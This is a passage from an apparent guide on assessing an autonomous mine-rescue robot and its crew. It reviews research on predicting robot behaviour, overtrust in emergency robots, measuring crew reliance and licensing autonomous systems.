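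Huang and colleagues studied when people would take control from a machine, which is closer to the question a crew faces. They trained two policies to steer a simulated car on a motorway. The two crashed at similar rates, but the weaker one failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty online participants saw each policy in ten critical situations, in random situations, or on a one-minute drive. They then looked at new situations and rated how likely they would be to take over. Only those who had seen the critical situations chose to take over significantly more often from the weaker policy. They also trusted the weaker policy less, but that difference could have been due to chance.

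The same people were also less inclined than the others to take over from either policy, including the weaker one. Huang and colleagues present the result as better-calibrated trust, and in part it is, but a demonstration that makes people more willing to leave a weak driving policy in control could also do harm.

Their earlier experiment, in which 72 people judged policies for the video game Pong, exposed a more serious problem: people found it hard to notice when a critical situation was missing. The researchers assembled sets of critical situations by hand and planted an error in some of them. Trust dropped sharply when a set showed the machine doing the wrong thing, but not significantly when a set left out a situation that the machine should have treated as critical.

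In the scout's case, this omission could be lethal. If its policy values a step onto a flooded shaft as highly as a step onto wet floor, the shaft doesn't count as critical and never appears in the clips. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance values of several agents, which helps if at least one agent's values reflect the danger. The assessor can also film situations from the list of possible surprises, whatever importance the scout's policy gives them. This also works for policies trained to imitate people, which usually have no Q-values.

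*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that viewers sometimes miss the part of a clip they are meant to watch, so each clip needs a mark at the moment of decision. Clips are also a poor way to grade a machine. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents can produce similar clips because they behave alike in their most important moments, even if one is far better overall.

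### Movement that shows where the machine is going

Designers can also make a machine easier to anticipate by changing how it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out. A robot hand that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring bottles is predictable, but for most of the reach nobody can tell which bottle it will take. Swinging wide to one side shows the goal sooner, but an observer who knew the goal wouldn't expect that path.

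Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model the observer as someone who asks how efficient the movement so far would be for each possible goal. In simplified form, and if all goals are equally likely at the start,

P(goal | movement so far) is proportional to e^(−extra cost),

where the extra cost is how much the detour so far adds to the cheapest route to that goal. Suppose the scout crosses a chamber with two exits 10 metres ahead, one 2 metres to the left of its starting line and the other 2 metres to the right, and each metre costs one unit. Halfway along the direct route to the right exit, it is 1 metre right of the line, and the model gives that exit a probability of 68 percent. If it swings out to 2.5 metres instead, the probability is 85 percent, and the scout walks about 40 centimetres further.

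To test the model, the researchers showed 432 online participants videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person, each reaching for one of two objects. On a seven-point scale, people rated the direct motions 0.8 points closer to what they expected than the legible ones. The legible motions let them name the goal sooner, with an average score of 6.75 against 5.73 for the direct ones. Both effects were small. For HERB, the direct reach matched people's expectations no better than the wide one. People share an idea of how a human arm moves, but not of how an unfamiliar machine does. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, each gave a different reason for the path they imagined. One expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and another expected it to push against the other object.

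In a test with 297 people, exaggerating the robot's swing made its goal clearer, but only up to a point, after which wider swings didn't help. A follow-up with 90 people found that an extreme swing lowered their confidence and led more of them to think the robot was heading for neither object. A wide swing can also take a robot closer to an obstacle than people expect, which is a serious drawback in a tunnel with rescuers along the wall.

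These were slowed-down videos, but in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also tested such motion with people physically collaborating with a robot, and reports better task performance, smoother teamwork and higher ratings of trust and comfort. A crew in thick smoke may not see the scout's path, so the scout would also need to signal a turn with a sound or a bright light. Neither signal would help the crew with a slab that the scout isn't going to report.

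### Swapping roles

Human teams sometimes train by swapping jobs, so that each member learns what the others must do and when. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-robot cross-training*, tried this in a virtual environment with pairs in which a person placed screws in three positions and a robot drilled them. In ordinary rounds, the robot recorded how the person responded to each of its actions and used this to estimate what the person would do next. In swapped rounds, the person did the drilling, and the robot increased the reward it assigned to every action the person chose. If the person always waited until all three screws were in place before drilling, the robot learned to wait as well.

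The experiment had 36 participants, recruited from MIT. Some swapped roles with the robot, while others trained it by rating each of its actions good, neutral or bad. The researchers set the robot to start with a way of working that the person didn't prefer. In the actual task, the pairs that had swapped roles spent 71 percent more time with person and robot both moving than the other pairs did. The people in those pairs also spent 41 percent less time idle and rated the robot as more trustworthy.

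The robot was learning too, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the people. The experiment also had no group that practised for as long in the normal roles, as most crews would otherwise do. The assessor would have to test the scout again after the training, because the training changes its policy.

A crew could still use the person's half of this training. A rescuer would sit at a screen with only the scout's camera pictures and gas readings, choose the scout's next action, and then see what it actually did. She would soon discover how little of the roof the camera shows in dust. Nikolaidis and Shah didn't test this one-sided version, so the assessor would have to check whether it improves her predictions.

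### Warning before a surprise

Most systems that explain themselves do so after somebody asks. In *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) proposed that a machine should anticipate what would surprise its human partners and briefly explain it beforehand. They argued that this would stop people from mistaking sound behaviour for a fault and losing trust. If the scout has slipped three times on the wet shale to the left, it could announce "turning right, left floor slippery" before it reaches the junction.

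To warn the crew of surprises, the scout needs some model of what they expect, as well as its own plan. If it announced every action, at a rate of one every ten seconds, the crew would hear 360 messages an hour and stop listening. If they would mispredict only one action in 20, announcing just those actions would take 18 messages an hour. The developer can identify these actions by asking rescuers to predict the scout's behaviour and recording their mistakes. But the scout can't warn of a surprise that comes from an error in its own model of the world, such as mistaking the flooded shaft for a wet floor.

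### What crews want a robot to tell them

*Underground mine rescue robotic systems* (2026) draws on interviews of about an hour each with ten specialists, seven of whom had experienced a real mine emergency. Nearly all put readings of methane, carbon monoxide and oxygen first. As one said, "if you don't have air quality numbers, the rest of it is irrelevant." They also wanted to see roof falls, water, heat, open and closed doors, and refuge chambers on a map that resembled the ones they had trained with and that they could correct by hand.

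The interviewees disagreed about how often the robot should report. One wanted data as fast as possible, and others wanted it every five minutes. Another preferred every 10 to 15 minutes, to have time to think, write up a plan and send it round the table. That longer interval suits a command post, but a rescuer within reach of the robot needs to know that it is about to turn. The two groups probably need separate messages. Several interviewees objected to putting everything on one screen. One wanted a beep to get the team's attention but no continuous alarm, which would be distracting.

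*First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Betta and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 22 emergency workers in eight countries about information that a robot has already interpreted, such as what an object is, where it is and what risk it poses. Asked how they would ideally receive this information, 21 chose vision, 19 sound and 11 vibration, though only four received it by vibration at the time. Vibration might suit someone in a smoke-filled tunnel whose radio is already busy.

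The respondents rated their experience of fatigue, lost concentration and overload at 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. They said the causes included 24-hour shifts, heat inside protective suits, fragmented information and having to make quick decisions with too little information. A robot meant to relieve these problems can therefore make them worse if it sends more messages.

On average, respondents would trust such information if it was 74.6 percent accurate and find it useful at 67.8 percent, but one of the mine specialists said that even a 1 percent failure rate was unacceptable. The specialist may have had a different kind of failure in mind, since a wrong label on a parked vehicle matters less than a breakdown underground. The most useful answer came from a respondent who would accept any level of accuracy as long as the crew knew what it was.

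Both studies collected opinions without testing an interface. Ruan and colleagues found their respondents through professional contacts, and most respondents already liked robots. In both studies, people asked mainly about the emergency and rarely about what the robot would do next. Most of Ruan's respondents thought robots in the field were not yet very advanced, and few of those robots could work fully autonomously, so people may not have had much reason to ask about the robot's next move.

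### Testing the crew's predictions

To test whether training has worked, the assessor can film the scout from where a rescuer would stand, then pause the footage at 20 decision points. At each one, every crew member writes down whether they expect the scout to walk on, turn, stop or back up. Fifteen points show conditions the training covers, and five show unfamiliar ones.

The recording has to stop before the scout begins to shift its weight, and nobody should discuss the answers until everyone has written them down. The assessor needs two sets of recordings, since people remember what they have seen. Half the crew can take set A before training and set B afterwards, and the other half can do the reverse. The right answers should also vary. If the scout walks on at 12 of the 20 points, somebody who always writes "walks on" scores 12 without knowing anything about the scout.

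In this invented case, the crew leader takes the test before and after a week of joint training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar points (15) | 10 | 15 |
| Unfamiliar points (5) | 2 | 2 |
| Total (20) | 12 | 17 |

The whole rise from 60 to 85 percent came from familiar conditions. Her three remaining mistakes all concern unfamiliar ones, which would happen less than once in 100 times if mistakes were equally likely at every point. She got two of the five unfamiliar points right, and somebody guessing at random among four answers would do at least that well 37 percent of the time. She has given no evidence that she can predict the scout in unfamiliar conditions. Five points are too few to measure how bad she is at it, since two right out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent.

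The assessor should conclude that the training worked for the conditions it covered, and let the crew rely on their predictions of the scout only in those conditions. Elsewhere, people need to stay out of its reach. The assessor should also examine the three mistakes more closely, because wrongly expecting the scout to stop could get somebody knocked down, while wrongly expecting it to walk on may waste a few seconds.

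If all five rescuers miss the same point, the fault probably lies with the scout's behaviour or the training, and the developer may have to add a signal. A rescuer who is the only one to miss a point may just need more practice. Five rescuers answering the same five questions cover only five situations, so the assessor should film more situations. Drilling the crew on the points they missed would raise the score but make those points familiar, so the next test would need new ones.

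A rescuer can correctly predict that the scout will do the wrong thing. For example, she may expect it to walk past a doubtful slab without reporting it. Her prediction is still very useful to the crew, because she will know to sound the slab by hand.

### What predictability costs

The assessor could also raise the scores by limiting the scout to behaviour that the crew already expects, but this may rule out better solutions. Suppose the usual route to a trapped miner takes ten minutes and a route through an old gallery takes seven. If the crew fails to predict the scout's turn into the gallery 60 percent of the time, and then loses ten minutes looking for it, the shortcut saves three minutes but the crew loses an average of six. If a warning cuts mispredictions to 10 percent, the average loss falls to one minute and the shortcut saves an average of two minutes overall.

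This calculation works for delays but not for injuries. Limiting the scout to actions the crew expects is easiest to defend where people are within its reach, a surprise could hurt them, and there is no time for a warning. For example, the scout might always pass people on the same side and never reverse without sounding a horn, even when another movement would be quicker. Where nobody is near and the crew can check the result before depending on it, there is little reason to forbid an unusual route or inspection order. The scout also needs freedom to do something unexpected when the expected action is dangerous. A crew may expect it to continue down the escape route, but if it detects gas there, it should stop and report it.

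Limiting the scout to expected behaviour assumes that the crew agrees on what to expect, and people didn't agree on this for HERB. It also doesn't make the scout safe, since a machine that crosses all standing water at the same pace is predictable but unsafe.

It is often better to keep the scout's useful behaviour and teach the crew to expect it. Dragan and Srinivasa's early results suggest that this has limits, because familiarity helped people less with movements that seemed unnatural to them. If a movement could injure someone and the crew still can't predict it after practice, the developer should remove it or the crew should keep its distance from the scout.

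## Checking that the crew's reliance matches the machine's competence

A rescuer may correctly predict in training that the scout will miss a crack in dusty air, but still walk under a roof it has reported as sound when smoke is closing in behind her. The assessor therefore has to check what the crew actually does with the scout's reports. In some experiments people kept following a robot that had already failed, and in others they gave up on one after a failure that seems milder, so the assessor can't assume that a crew will make either mistake.

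### Questionnaires, behaviour and the body

A questionnaire records what people are willing to say they believe. It is cheap and the easiest way to learn that a rescuer trusts the scout's gas readings but not its judgement of the roof. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that most experimenters hand out the questionnaire after a short, scripted encounter, so they learn little about how trust changed. A general rating of the robot also poorly predicts whether someone will accept its report about a particular slab.

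People's reported trust in a robot may depend more on its manner than on its usefulness. Heron and Lau had people solve two puzzles with a small talking robot, with no researcher in the room. One version offered encouragement and help when it inferred that the person was struggling, while the other mostly answered questions. People reported more trust in the encouraging version, but their accuracy on the puzzles was not reliably higher with it. The study was a small pilot without full randomisation, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

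Behaviour is more directly tied to whether people get hurt. An observer can record whether a rescuer follows the scout, how near she stays to it and how often she checks its reports. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues also track people's eye movements, which can show whether they saw an exit before they walked past it. But these records don't show why the rescuer followed the scout.

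Instruments can record heart rate, pupil size and brain activity continuously without interrupting anyone. These measurements indicate that something has affected a person, but rarely what it was. A rescuer's heart would race in a burning mine whether or not she trusted the scout. An assessor can use the recordings to choose which moments to ask her about, but not as a trust score.

Stated trust and reliance can differ even when people answer honestly. Suppose the crew leader rates the scout's roof reports at four out of ten, but sounding the roof by hand takes ten minutes and she has air for twelve. She will probably rely on the scout anyway. Another rescuer may rate them at nine and still sound the roof because the mine's rules require it. People also fill in questionnaires when they have time to think, which they may not have had when they acted.

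### Following a robot that has already failed

The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from a mock fire. For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech asked volunteers to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some volunteers it went to the wrong room first and travelled in a circle twice. While the volunteers read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot, now lit in red, was pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had come in by.

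All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those 13 not to follow. With only 13 people, the true rate for this group could plausibly be as low as about 75 percent, which would still be high for a robot that had just got lost.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports a total of 42 volunteers, most of them students. Sixteen of them took part in smaller trials. In some of these, the robot stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down, but people still followed it during the alarm. They questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. In one trial, it pointed six people to a dark room with a couch partly blocking the door. According to Gizmodo, two squeezed past the couch into the room, two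 stood beside the robot until the researchers came to get them, and two left through the emergency exit. All six later said they wouldn't trust the robot again.

It isn't clear that people in the main experiment were wrong to follow the robot. The smoke was in the hallway they had come in by, so a sensible person might have preferred the back exit without trusting the robot. The dark-room trial is better evidence of overtrust, but it had only six participants. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment.

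A team at the University of California, Merced, and its partners built a virtual-reality test that addresses some of these doubts. In the method Holbrook and colleagues describe, a robot first shows the participant round a virtual university building. It then gives the participant two minutes to explore and explains that any visible exit leads back to the elevator. In a second building, the robot makes two navigation errors and says it is confused. Gunfire then starts, and people run for the nearest exits. The robot asks the participant to follow it and eventually heads for a distant exit near the shooter. In a comparison condition, the robot instead announces an emergency and switches itself off.

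In December 2026 the press reported results from 298 students, which the team had published in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* reports that nearly three in five followed the robot into danger after it had lost its way and admitted its mistakes. A Korean news report, *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), puts the figure at 59 percent and describes a fire scenario as well as a shooting, with a device worn round the neck that gave off the smell of smoke and a heater for warmth. When the robot switched itself off, every participant fled or hid, so the students who ignored the exits were probably not treating the emergency as a game, though some may have thought that the researchers wanted them to follow.

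The humanlike robot persuaded 69 percent of students to follow it. For the less humanlike one, the Korean report gives 49 percent, and a Russian report, Подмосковье сегодня's *За роботом хоть в огонь*, gives 46 to 49 percent. If the team divided the students evenly among these two robots and the one that switched off, about 100 met each, and a 20-point gap would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. Appearance probably mattered, but almost half the students followed the less humanlike robot. Students who followed tended to like the robot, and liking it predicted following better than thinking it intelligent did. A questionnaire that asked only about the robot's competence would have missed the link with liking.

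People also defer to robots when nobody is leading them anywhere. Holbrook, Holman and Clingo (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people simulated control of an armed drone. After a participant made a choice, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. The researchers had warned participants that its advice could be wrong. Eurasia Review's *People Facing Life-Or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust In AI* reports that people changed their minds about two thirds of the time when it disagreed. Their first choices were right about 70 percent of the time and their final choices about 50 percent, so they would have done better to ignore it. When it agreed, they became more confident, even though its agreement was random. Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the advice was worthless.

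### Taking back control, and losing trust

In 2011 the European project NIFTi tested rescue robots in a mock tunnel accident at an Italian fire service training site. *How Could We Model Cohesiveness in Team Social Fabric in Human-Robot Teams* (Kruijff, 2012) describes seven operators who each worked from a remote command post for about 45 minutes. Their ground robot could drive itself to points they chose, but when they weren't sure what it was doing, they gave it small movement commands or drove it by hand. They rated their mental workload as average, but more objective observations indicated frustration and stress, so the ratings alone would have understated the strain they were under.

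Taking over from the robot was undertrust only if the robot would have done better alone. Kruijff presents early observations without success rates for manual or autonomous driving, and attributes part of the stress to technical failures, so some operators may have been right to take over.

In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when robots stop answering. They recruited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter to search a large room in Bristol for gas leaks with two wheeled robots. Hidden researchers drove the robots. Participants could inspect some pipes alone but had to call a robot to help with five damaged ones. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding for three minutes.

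| Average per person | Robots always available | Robots unavailable for three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the robots | 12.4 | 35.4 |
| Inspections done with a robot | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Inspections done alone | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Time taken | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

People who went through the outage reported less trust afterwards than the others, but the number of inspections they did with a robot did not reliably differ. They could not finish the job without a robot, so this number would have fallen only if they had left pipes unchecked. An assessor would have missed the loss of trust by looking only at completed inspections, and might have expected people to stop working with the robots after looking only at the questionnaire.

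In interviews, some participants explained the silence as a signal fault, others thought the robots had something more important to do, and some found them rude or selfish. One first suspected a fault and began to doubt the robots' integrity only after three or four failed calls. Most thought robots could regain their trust by communicating properly or explaining what had gone wrong. Some trusted them again once they responded, though not fully, and one ended up with "half trust". Milivojevic and colleagues gave the questionnaire only before and after the task, so they couldn't measure how far trust fell during the outage or how much of it came back.

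Errors in conversation can also make people stop taking a robot's advice. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) describe their Science Robotics study in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*. Fifty people talked and made joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot that gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some of them and stayed motionless with the others. An Israeli news report, סרוגים's *הבעות פנים ברובוטים*, adds that a hidden operator ran Pepper from a script. Pepper made no mistakes in two sessions, but in the third it interrupted people, gave irrelevant answers, reasoned badly and asked them to repeat themselves. The expressive robot's influence on people's decisions then fell by more than half.

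Frank Krueger, one of the researchers, concluded that mistakes count against a charming robot more than a plain one. The evidence he and his colleagues describe supports this only in part. Errors reduced trust and influence with both versions, but expressiveness changed how people's brains responded to the errors. A designer therefore shouldn't expect people to forgive a machine's errors just because it looks plain.

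The same study shows how physiological measures could be misread. Oxytocin rose when the expressive robot made errors, and people with higher levels trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. Because people associate this hormone with affection, someone who had measured only oxytocin could have mistaken suspicion for affection.

### Why people followed some robots and abandoned others

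The studies differ in when the machine failed and in what else people could do.

| Situation | When the machine failed | Alternative to relying on it | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock fire | Minutes before the alarm | Leave by the smoky way they had come | All 26 followed |
| Mock fire with a dark room | During the emergency | Leave by the emergency exit | Two of six entered the room, two waited, two left |
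| Virtual fire or shooting | Before and during the emergency | Use a nearby exit or hide | 59 percent followed |
| Mock tunnel accident | While the operator was using it | Drive it by hand | Operators took control when unsure |
| Search for gas leaks | For three minutes during the search | Work alone, except on the damaged pipes | Reported less trust but did about as many joint inspections |
| Conversation with Pepper | In the conversation itself | Ignore its advice | Took less of its advice |

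Danger and time pressure probably explain part of the difference. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The comparison is useful because some of the same researchers studied the same kind of task, although the earlier work also lacked a physical robot. The team in Merced argues that extreme stress narrows people's attention and makes them more inclined to depend on others. The participants talking to Pepper, by contrast, had time to notice that its suggestions made no sense, and they could ignore it without consequence.

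It also matters how easily people can manage without the robot. A NIFTi operator could take over at a touchscreen in a command post, while someone fleeing a fire has to reject the only guidance available and find an exit. The kind of failure also limits what people can do. They can follow a robot's wrong directions into danger, but have no directions to follow if it stops responding.

The timing of the error seems to matter too. People questioned mistakes they saw during the emergency but discounted those made before the alarm, perhaps because finding a conference room seemed to have little to do with escaping a fire. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because most people in Merced still followed the robot when it led them toward visible flames or the sound of gunfire.

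If these explanations are right, the same crew could make both errors on one shift. The crew might drive the scout by hand on the way in, when they have time to worry about it, and follow it without checking on the way out. Their average reliance over the whole shift would then look reasonable.

None of these percentages is a good estimate for a rescue crew. Most or all of the participants in both evacuation studies were students, and they had known the robot for only minutes. Only two of the 22 people in Bristol worked in the emergency services. Rescuers might follow a bad robot less often because they train to look for exits and distrust smoke, or more often because they train to stay with their team and obey whoever is leading.

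The danger was simulated as well. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* compared the same robot-guided evacuation in virtual reality and in a physical building. People's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot were very similar in both. This is good evidence that virtual reality can replace a staged evacuation, but both emergencies were staged. Nobody can ethically test whether people would follow a failed robot into a fire that could kill them. Real danger might make people look harder for an exit, or it might make them more desperate for guidance.

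### Fifty episodes with the scout

An assessor can measure how much a particular crew relies on the scout. In this invented check, the crew works in a training gallery with the mock ceiling panels, so the assessor knows which panels are loose and nobody can get hurt. An episode is any moment when the scout gives a report that should affect what the crew does next. The crew "relied" if it acted on the report without checking it, and "declined" if it checked first or did something else. The assessor has to set these definitions beforehand, because people will disagree about how to classify a rescuer who walks under the panel while tapping it.

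| | Scout right | Scout wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew relied | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Crew declined | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 34 | 16 | 50 |

The crew relied on the scout in 38 of 50 episodes (76 percent), and the scout was right in 34 (68 percent). These totals don't show whether the crew relied on the scout at the right times, although they are close enough to suggest well-calibrated trust. The crew followed 30 of the 34 correct reports (88 percent) and 8 of the 16 wrong ones (50 percent).

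The crew was not simply guessing. If it had declined 12 reports at random, it would have caught eight or more of the errors less than once in 100 times. But its ability to notice errors may not be enough. Suppose that following a wrong report does nine times as much harm as following a right one does good, the ratio that gives a 90 percent pass mark. The crew's result is then

30 − 9 × 8 = −42,

and it would have done better to ignore the scout throughout.

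To find out what went wrong, the assessor can separate the episodes by condition.

| | Clear air (30 episodes) | Dust (20 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Scout right | 27 (90 percent) | 7 (35 percent) |
| Crew relied | 29 (97 percent) | 9 (45 percent) |
| Correct reports followed | 26 of 27 | 4 of 7 |
| Wrong reports followed | 3 of 3 | 5 of 13 |

The crew knows that dust makes the scout worse, and relies on it less there. But it still relies on the scout in nearly half of the dusty episodes, when the scout is usually wrong. If the crew declined every report in dust, it would avoid five of the eight mistakes but lose four correct reports. In clear air, the crew followed all three of the scout's wrong reports, perhaps because nothing distinguished them from correct ones. Three errors are too few to be sure, but they justify staging more in clear air.

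The overall figure is also uncertain, because 8 followed errors out of 16 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 25 to 75 percent. The 50 episodes may also come from five rescuers who behave quite differently. If one man follows everything and the others are careful, only he needs help.

If the scout were wrong only 5 percent of the time, the assessor would need about 320 episodes to see 16 errors. The assessor can plant false reports instead, but a crew that encounters one every few minutes will become more suspicious than it would be on duty. It's better to spread the false reports over several weeks of ordinary training, after the crew has agreed to exercises that include them without warning.

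After each episode, the assessor can ask the rescuer how sure she was that the roof was sound. If she confidently followed a wrong report, she misjudged the scout. If she followed it despite doubts, something else stopped her from checking, such as lack of time, the crew leader's pace or not having a hammer. Teaching her more about the scout's weaknesses would help in the first case but probably not in the second.

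### What to change when the check fails

If the crew relies on the scout because they like it, the developer's easiest change may be to remove any face, friendly voice or gestures that the work doesn't need. The results from Merced suggest that this would help, but not enough, since almost half the students followed the less humanlike robot. In the drone experiments, people changed their minds about two thirds of the time even when the robot looked nothing like a person. The developer should keep the lights and movements that show where the scout is about to go, because they help people stay out of its way.

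The scout's wording may matter more. A report such as "no loose slabs seen, camera half covered" gives a frightened person something to judge, whereas "follow me" tells her to obey. But explanations can backfire. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated an emergency in which a robot gave directions that differed from the movement of the crowd. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained itself. This helps if the robot is right and the crowd is wrong, but a robot can also give a convincing explanation for a mistake.

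The assessor should therefore repeat the check with any new wording and look at both correct and wrong reports. Suppose the crew now follows 33 of 34 correct reports, up from 30, but also 12 of 16 wrong ones, up from 8. The new wording has persuaded the crew to follow more reports of both kinds, which makes them less safe. A good change would reduce the number of wrong reports the crew follows without greatly reducing the number of correct ones.

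Restoring trust after a failure needs similar care. If a radio fault silences the scout, telling the crew the cause and when the scout will respond again may stop them from concluding that it is useless. But if the developer hasn't repaired the fault, an apology that restores trust will lead the crew to rely on a machine that may fail again. The robots in Merced all admitted their errors, and most students followed them anyway. Without a comparison group of robots that made no admissions, nobody can tell whether the admissions made students more cautious or more trusting. Even after a repair, the crew should not rely on the scout for the task it failed until they have seen it succeed at that task.

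Training is the better remedy when the crew misjudges the scout in a condition that people can recognise, such as dust. The mock fire suggests that lessons from a calm demonstration of the scout's errors may not carry over to an emergency, so the crew should practise catching those errors in smoke, with an alarm sounding and little time. They should also practise what to do when they can't rely on the scout. In the dusty gallery, they could stop, announce that nobody has checked the roof, and sound it by hand. If the crew rejects too many correct reports, they may need to see more of the scout's successes in those conditions, or get clearer signals of what it is doing.

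When the scout's errors look exactly like correct reports, training won't help, and the assessor has to change the scout's task. The scout could mark the loose slabs it finds, while a rescuer sounds every stretch of roof before the others walk under it, including the stretches the scout has reported as safe. The crew would save less time, but a wrong report alone would no longer send anyone under a loose slab.

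## Granting, widening and withdrawing permission to work near people

Once the assessor knows how the scout performs in tests, how far to believe its self-assessments and how the crew behaves around it, the remaining decisions are what the scout may do near people, who has to watch it and what would end the permission. Regulators and hospitals make such decisions about drivers, pilots and trainee doctors, and several researchers have proposed qualifying machines in a similar way.

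### A driving test for machines

Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan argued that self-driving cars should have to pass a licensing test. According to the university's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, most licensing tests for people check eyesight, knowledge of traffic rules and physical skill at driving. Cars from different makers have different sensors, maps and software, so they will drive differently. Fortune (2015) reported that a car that couldn't yet cope with every driving situation would get something like a learner's permit. Staff at Mcity, a research partnership at the same university, later proposed a two-part assessment in The Hill that includes a "Driver's Licensing Test".

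Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, developed the idea in *Adaptation of Human Licensing Examinations to the Certification of Autonomous Systems* (2019). The blog post *What a Navy Pilot Says About Driverless Cars* (2018) pointed out that California tested the eyesight of human drivers but not the technology that combines a driverless car's sensor data. An eye test for the scout might require it to find a crack of a given width, from a given distance, through smoke of a given density.

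*Informing Autonomous System Design* (Cummings, 2018) relates reasoning based on skills, rules and knowledge to expertise and uncertainty. For the scout, keeping its balance on gravel would be a skill, and waiting for a stretcher team to pass would be following a rule. Deciding what to do when a tunnel on its map has collapsed would take knowledge. An examiner can test balance and waiting with repeated trials, but tunnels can collapse in so many ways that a good decision at one collapse is weak evidence that the scout will decide well at the next.

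In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings also made permission depend on uncertainty. She considered autonomous weapons suitable for fixed, well-mapped targets, which a Tomahawk missile hits more accurately than a pilot can. For moving targets, she would first require proof that a weapon performs significantly better than people in similar circumstances. But she wrote that engineers couldn't predict when a vision system would misidentify something, especially in unforeseen conditions. A machine could therefore meet her standard in every test and still fail in untested conditions.

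A World Economic Forum article (2018) by a developer of autonomous shuttles uses trials of new medicines as a model, in which researchers give a drug to a few volunteers before they give it to thousands. An assessor could similarly start the scout in empty galleries and let people in later.

*Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. That may well be right, but trust built this way can be misplaced. People in a mock fire followed a lost robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", and a crew might also defer to a licensed scout even if its examination was poor.

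*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* sets out a licensing scheme for machines that keep learning. It comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US defence department. The scheme addresses the problem that comprehensive testing is impractical or impossible when a machine's response to the same input can change. Developers and users gather evidence throughout development and operation, and an authority licenses the machine only within limits that testing has identified. Some licences would cover only particular combinations of people and machine. This would suit the scout, because a crew that has learned to anticipate it can work safely where newcomers can't. If three of the five rescuers left, the licence would lapse until their replacements had trained.

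### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and infers how well the learner will drive in situations the test didn't cover. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends looking for whatever licensing authorities assume about people without testing it, such as that a pilot wants to live and so won't crash on purpose. Authorities also set a minimum age, which is rough evidence of a maturity that no driving test measures.

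Clearing an aircraft for flight assumes that its pilot will use good judgement in an emergency. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* explains that naval officials certify the aircraft as safe in the hands of a qualified pilot. A commanding officer qualifies the pilot, based largely on trust in her decisions when conditions aren't normal. If software replaces the pilot, nobody has certified the decisions it will make in those conditions.

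Suppose safe work in a gallery takes 40 abilities and the examiner tests five. If each of the other 35 has a 95 percent chance of being good enough, independently of the rest, there is only a 17 percent chance that all of them are (0.95³⁵). The chance is far higher for a human rescuer, because people who have some of these abilities tend to have the others. This may not be true of the scout, so its examination has to include things that would be absurd to test in a person, such as whether it notices a boulder.

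Even trained people are less uniform than this suggests. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* estimates that 98 percent of graduating paediatric residents were ready to care for newborns unsupervised, 77 percent to resuscitate and stabilise a patient, and 53 percent to handle behavioural and mental health. If these figures cover the same residents, at least 45 percent were ready to care for newborns unsupervised but not to handle behavioural and mental health unsupervised.

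Engineers can test a machine in ways they could not test a person. They can copy the scout's policy onto a hundred computers, run each copy on thousands of recorded galleries overnight, and reset its memory between runs. They can also repeat a mistake exactly, changing one detail to see whether the mistake disappears. But a recording contains only what the camera captured on the route the scout took. If a new version turns left where the old one turned right, engineers need a simulator or a real gallery to find out what it would do next.

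When a scout shows a flaw in a task, the assessor should suspend that task for every scout that runs the same policy, because they probably share the flaw. This differs from the practice for human rescuers, where one can lose her certificate after a mistake while her colleagues keep theirs.

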